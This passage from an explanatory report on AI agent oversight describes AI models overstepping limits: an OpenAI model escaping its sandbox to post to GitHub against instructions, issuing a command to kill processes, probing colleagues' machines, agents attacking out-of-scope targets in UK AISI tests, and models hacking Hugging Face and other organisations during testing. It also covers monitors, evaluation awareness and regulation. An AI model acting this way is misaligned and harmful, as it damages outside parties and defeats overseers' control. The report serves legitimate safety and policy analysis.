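The simulation also covers one response at a time. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments with chat, but it may matter more for agents. Harm in long tasks often builds up from an agent's own earlier choices, and the new agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own because it starts from a history that an older agent produced.

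A replay uses past users' requests to predict how an agent will behave with future users. But people will give a more capable agent harder jobs and connect it to new tools, and a replay can't include jobs that nobody has tried yet. Even with the same model, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one release than it changed from one release to the next. Updates to the standing instructions may account for some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, and caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

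Outsiders can't repeat the forecasts, because the conversations are private. The researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data, and they were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. This is useful to independent auditors of chatbots. Nobody has shown that a public collection works as well for agents, whose behaviour depends on private files and tools.

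### The model that kept trying

Five weeks after OpenAI published the method, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model whose failures OpenAI's tests had missed. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for another way to proceed.

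In one case, a user told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model also had instructions from a public benchmark to submit results on GitHub, and after about an hour it got past its sandbox and submitted them there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem in steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

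OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a trajectory-level monitor, which judges the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. If the sequence seems to be heading past a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

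OpenAI doesn't say whether deployment simulation was one of the tests that missed these failures. Simulation might well have missed the GitHub case, because a model imitating a sandbox can reproduce the restrictions the sandbox's designers intended but is unlikely to reproduce a flaw nobody knew about. The new model found the flaw because it was persistent and was running in the real sandbox.

### A small replay

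Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that the ones they missed were all low severity.

This is weak evidence, mainly because OpenAI gives no counts. If it had replayed 20 cases and found no severe misses, the true rate of severe misses could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI acknowledges that a rerun doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, so a run without a miss may mean that the model did nothing wrong that time. OpenAI also already knew about these incidents when it designed the safeguards. Apollo's test of Claude Code's classifier was better in this respect because it used held-out attacks.

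The label "low severity" is also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. A company that grades misses by the damage done will underrate those that were harmless by luck.

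OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. This evidence is more relevant than the replay because it comes from monitored real work, but it covers only limited internal use. OpenAI's reasoning monitors also had not covered the evaluations from which agents broke into Hugging Face that month.

### Tests built from incidents

Tests built from incidents still have a clear advantage over invented ones, because the behaviour they test for has occurred at least once. OpenAI reports that improving its model's results on incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in later use.

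UK AISI built a simulated test for GPT-6 Astra based on cases in which agents had interfered with real open-source projects. The agent gets a hard hacking challenge in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident, while other models simulate everything it can reach. According to the Astra system card, the agent went after targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The clearer instructions prevented most of this behaviour, but 2 runs in 500 would still be too many for a company that runs thousands of agents.

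Evaluation awareness makes even this result hard to interpret. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets it correctly recognises as fake, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. An agent that suspects it is being tested may therefore behave worse, and do real harm if it is wrong. AISI is running further experiments on this.

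### Staged release

Simulation can't include every real condition, so the remaining uncertainty has to be resolved in use. In a staged release, a developer limits an agent's users or powers at first and extends its access only after a period without serious problems. OpenAI now requires new models in Astra's class to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricts their use for a period before most staff can use them as coding agents. It released GPT-5.6 first as a preview and continued testing before the broader release.

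The size of each stage determines what it can reveal. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in *N* tasks, a company needs to observe about 3*N* tasks. Maria's company could first replay old invoices against a fake bank, and then proceed like this:

| Stage | Invoices | If no payment goes wrong, the true error rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes payments and a person makes them | 300 | 1% |
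| The agent pays invoices of up to £100 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| The agent pays invoices of up to £5,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit on each payment keeps losses low while the company learns. If 1% of payments in the middle stage went wrong, the company would lose at most about £3,000. Testing in simulation first makes the early stages safer because the company can fix the failures that are easy to find. The early stages then reveal failures that the simulation was not detailed enough to produce.

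These figures assume that later invoices resemble earlier ones. An attacker who knows about the limits can wait until they rise, so attack tests are still necessary before each increase. The company must also detect failures while the stage is running. Maria's company learned of its wrong payment only weeks later, so a one-week stage would have appeared free of errors.

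## What do laws and standards require, and what do companies do?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to log what "high-risk" AI systems do, give someone a stop button and test the systems before release. Maria's company doesn't have to do any of this for its agent, because an agent that pays suppliers normally isn't high-risk. Guidance from Singapore and the United States applies to many more agents, but it is voluntary.

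### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The Act puts some duties on providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and others on deployers, which use it in their work.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs have three purposes: spotting when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

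For other high-risk systems, the provider must decide which events are relevant. It might log only tool names and error messages, but then an investigator couldn't see the arguments passed to each tool, where the inputs came from or who approved the action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even fuller technical logs fall short of the Act where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. No court has ruled on this reading, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

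Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers, who must also report serious incidents. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Six months would have been long enough for Maria's payment, which was discovered within weeks, but not for a fraud discovered in an annual audit.

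The rules on oversight are more detailed. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state matters if an agent is stopped halfway through restructuring a database. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

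Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often they catch a bad output. It requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this double check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

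Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and probability thresholds in advance and test the system against them before release. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to inputs that outsiders design to mislead the model. That description fits prompt injection well. But the Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider could choose a lenient threshold or test only with old attacks that its model already resists.

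### Which agents are covered, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes, which include recruiting staff, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system in one of these products is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an independent safety assessment.

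Most of the agents in the incidents above fall outside both groups. Replit's agent wrote software and OpenClaw sorted email, and neither purpose is on the list. Even a listed use is exempt if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider decides whether this exemption applies, but must document its reasons and show them to authorities on request.

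General-purpose agents are hard to classify because their users can give them new tasks. If Maria's company told its accounts agent to rank job applicants as well, it would be using the agent for a listed high-risk purpose. An employee could probably make this change with one sentence in a prompt, and Article 25 would then treat the company as the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

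In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Providers of agents often switch to a new model within months, which may well count as a significant change.

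The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety function to exclude systems intended only for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance. It also lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that describe what an inspection body is qualified to assess, but this code doesn't make agents high-risk.

Lawmakers did strengthen enforcement by letting the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI, order companies under its supervision to keep any data and documents it needs to check compliance. The office could therefore stop a company from deleting relevant logs when the six months are up.

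Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate set of duties, whatever their customers do with the models. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), these developers must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offences and AI acting outside human control. These duties don't apply to Maria's company, but they may apply to the developer of the model its agent uses.

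### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026, as announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, define significant checkpoints that require a person's approval, test the agent and inform its users. An update in May added advice on automation bias and on systems of several agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

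Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. But according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they bought from someone else.

In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more specialised framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It is for agents that can act on their own, for example by making payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit. Fintech News Singapore reports that it covers how an institution authorises an action, when it brings in a person and how it records the decision before the action runs. This is close to the combination of provenance log, trigger and escalation path that would have helped Maria's company.

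SAFR isn't binding either. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS has separately consulted on broader guidelines for AI risk. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) says these include testing in proportion to the risk of each use.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on identifying agents and controlling what they may do, which could help with the problem of shared credentials. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on these questions and on auditing, defences against prompt injection and "non-repudiation", which means being able to prove who did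 something so that they can't later deny it.

The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November talk on the feedback and next steps. NIST also launched a wider initiative on agent standards in February and asked for information on agent security. None of this creates a duty, though companies may later write a finished standard into their contracts.

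| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Singapore's framework for agents | SAFR | NIST's draft on identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No | No |
| What must a log contain? | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | No duty | No duty; advises recording decisions before actions run | No rule; asks how to audit agents |
| Who must be able to stop the agent? | The people assigned to oversee it | No duty; advises approval at checkpoints | No duty; advises referring some actions to a person | No rule |
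| What must the company test beforehand? | Performance against preset thresholds, robustness and security | No duty; advises testing | No duty; focuses on checks at runtime | No rule |
| Must it measure effectiveness? | The system's accuracy, but not the reviewers' catch rate | No duty; advises guarding against automation bias | No duty | No rule |

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, provides the best evidence on commercial products. It compiles public information, up to the end of 2025, on 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including chat assistants, agents that operate a web browser and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

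| What Staufer and colleagues found | Products, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without detailed tool records | 6 |
| No monitoring of use, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Documented sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Published results of internal safety tests | 5 |
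| Documented testing by an outside party | 3 |

Stop controls are the most common of these safeguards, but they vary in quality. Four autonomous products had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only allowed stopping every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment. An employee who suspects one agent may hesitate to do that because it would interrupt everyone else's work.

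The business platforms also disclosed the least about safety. Across eight topics, such as sandboxing and known incidents, Staufer and colleagues found no information in 66% of cases for these platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight. Seven of the 13 business platforms described safeguards that customers could set up but didn't mention a sandbox, which leaves much of the safety work to companies like Maria's.

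These figures measure only what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, and a developer may have controls that it describes only to paying customers. The researchers invited the developers to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. A documented control may also fail when someone needs it, as Summer Yue found with OpenClaw. The index predates most of the changes companies made in 2026, so they have probably closed some of the gaps.

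Much less is known about the firms that deploy agents. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. They warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest, and the figure doesn't measure how many of these organisations keep usable logs or have ever practised stopping an agent.

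In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that lawmakers assume businesses can monitor agents in ways that most can't. For a bank that uses agents to help take on new clients, they say it would be impractical to log every step, expensive to check everything with AI, and hard to find enough experts to review the alerts.

Reviewing alerts seems the most serious of the three problems. The earlier estimate suggests that storing text logs is cheap, and automated checks can become cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used a two-stage check, like the one in auto mode, to reduce the extra computing needed for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. But deciding whether an agent wrongly turned down a client still takes someone who understands the rules.

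One recommendation is to monitor high-stakes agents more closely and record less about the rest. This is hard to follow because a company has to know in advance which agents are dangerous. For example, an agent that summarises meetings may look harmless but can become dangerous when someone connects it to the company's email.

### Should the law require human approval?

Oversight rules can require a person to approve certain actions, or only require that someone can intervene. Anthropic favours the second approach. It argued in its February 2026 study of how people use agents that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that the focus should be on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because an agent that stops less often for approval is easier to sell.

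Requiring human approval for particular kinds of action is a more serious proposal than requiring it for every tool call, which hardly anyone seems to want. EU lawmakers required it for biometric identification, and Singapore's government recommends it at significant checkpoints.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that approval alone is not a sufficient control. He says a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint reduces, and the industry needs evidence of where human review catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. He would still have a person review suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient.

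Pan bases his argument partly on cost, citing a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable cost of running one bank's customer-service agent. This is one example quoted by a vendor, so it can't represent the industry. If the estimate is roughly right, halving the oversight would cut the bank's variable costs for that agent by more than a third.

The same figure can also support the other side, because saving so much gives companies a strong reason to review less. A rule that only requires the ability to intervene won't prevent this. A company could install a stop button and assign it to one person who has 50 agents to watch. A stop button also can't recover the £4,800 that Maria's agent has already sent.

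Supporters of Anthropic's position can reply that compulsory approval may also be mostly a formality, since testers in Anthropic's own study approved most of the dangerous commands. This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every action, but a weaker one against requiring it for a short list of serious actions, because people did much better in Yan's experiment, where the prompts were clearer and unwanted actions more common.

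The two kinds of rule are also compatible. A report on managing the risks of agents that accompanies the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) treats "interruptibility" and "human oversight" as separate principles. A law could require a working stop control for every agent that acts on live systems, but require human approval only for payments to new accounts or permanent deletions above a certain size.

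Such a law would still need to require evidence that the review works, as Pan asks. Suppose two banks both require approval for large transfers, but reviewers catch 80% of the fraudulent ones at one bank and 10% at the other. Both banks would comply with a rule that only requires approval, and neither would have to find out what share its reviewers catch. Regulators could require large deployers to run planted test prompts and report the results, including how often reviewers refuse legitimate transfers.

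### Do the duties cover agents in testing?

Rules for products may not apply to an agent that escapes during a developer's own tests. California and the European Commission are examining this question under very different laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases are confirmed attacks on outsiders.

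The state relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it doesn't need to show that OpenAI released the agents as a product. It argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the injunctions that California requests matter more because they could change how OpenAI runs its tests. No court had ruled on the claims as of 17 November.

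The European case also involves Anthropic. During security tests, a testing partner's configuration error gave Claude access to the real internet instead of a simulated environment, and Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received replies from both companies on 24 November. The Commission had asked how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies and how each developer had since changed its risk assessments.

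The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, not accidental escapes. However, Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. That duty would do little to reduce development risks if it began only at release. The exemption may still protect OpenAI in part, because one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was never released.

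Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
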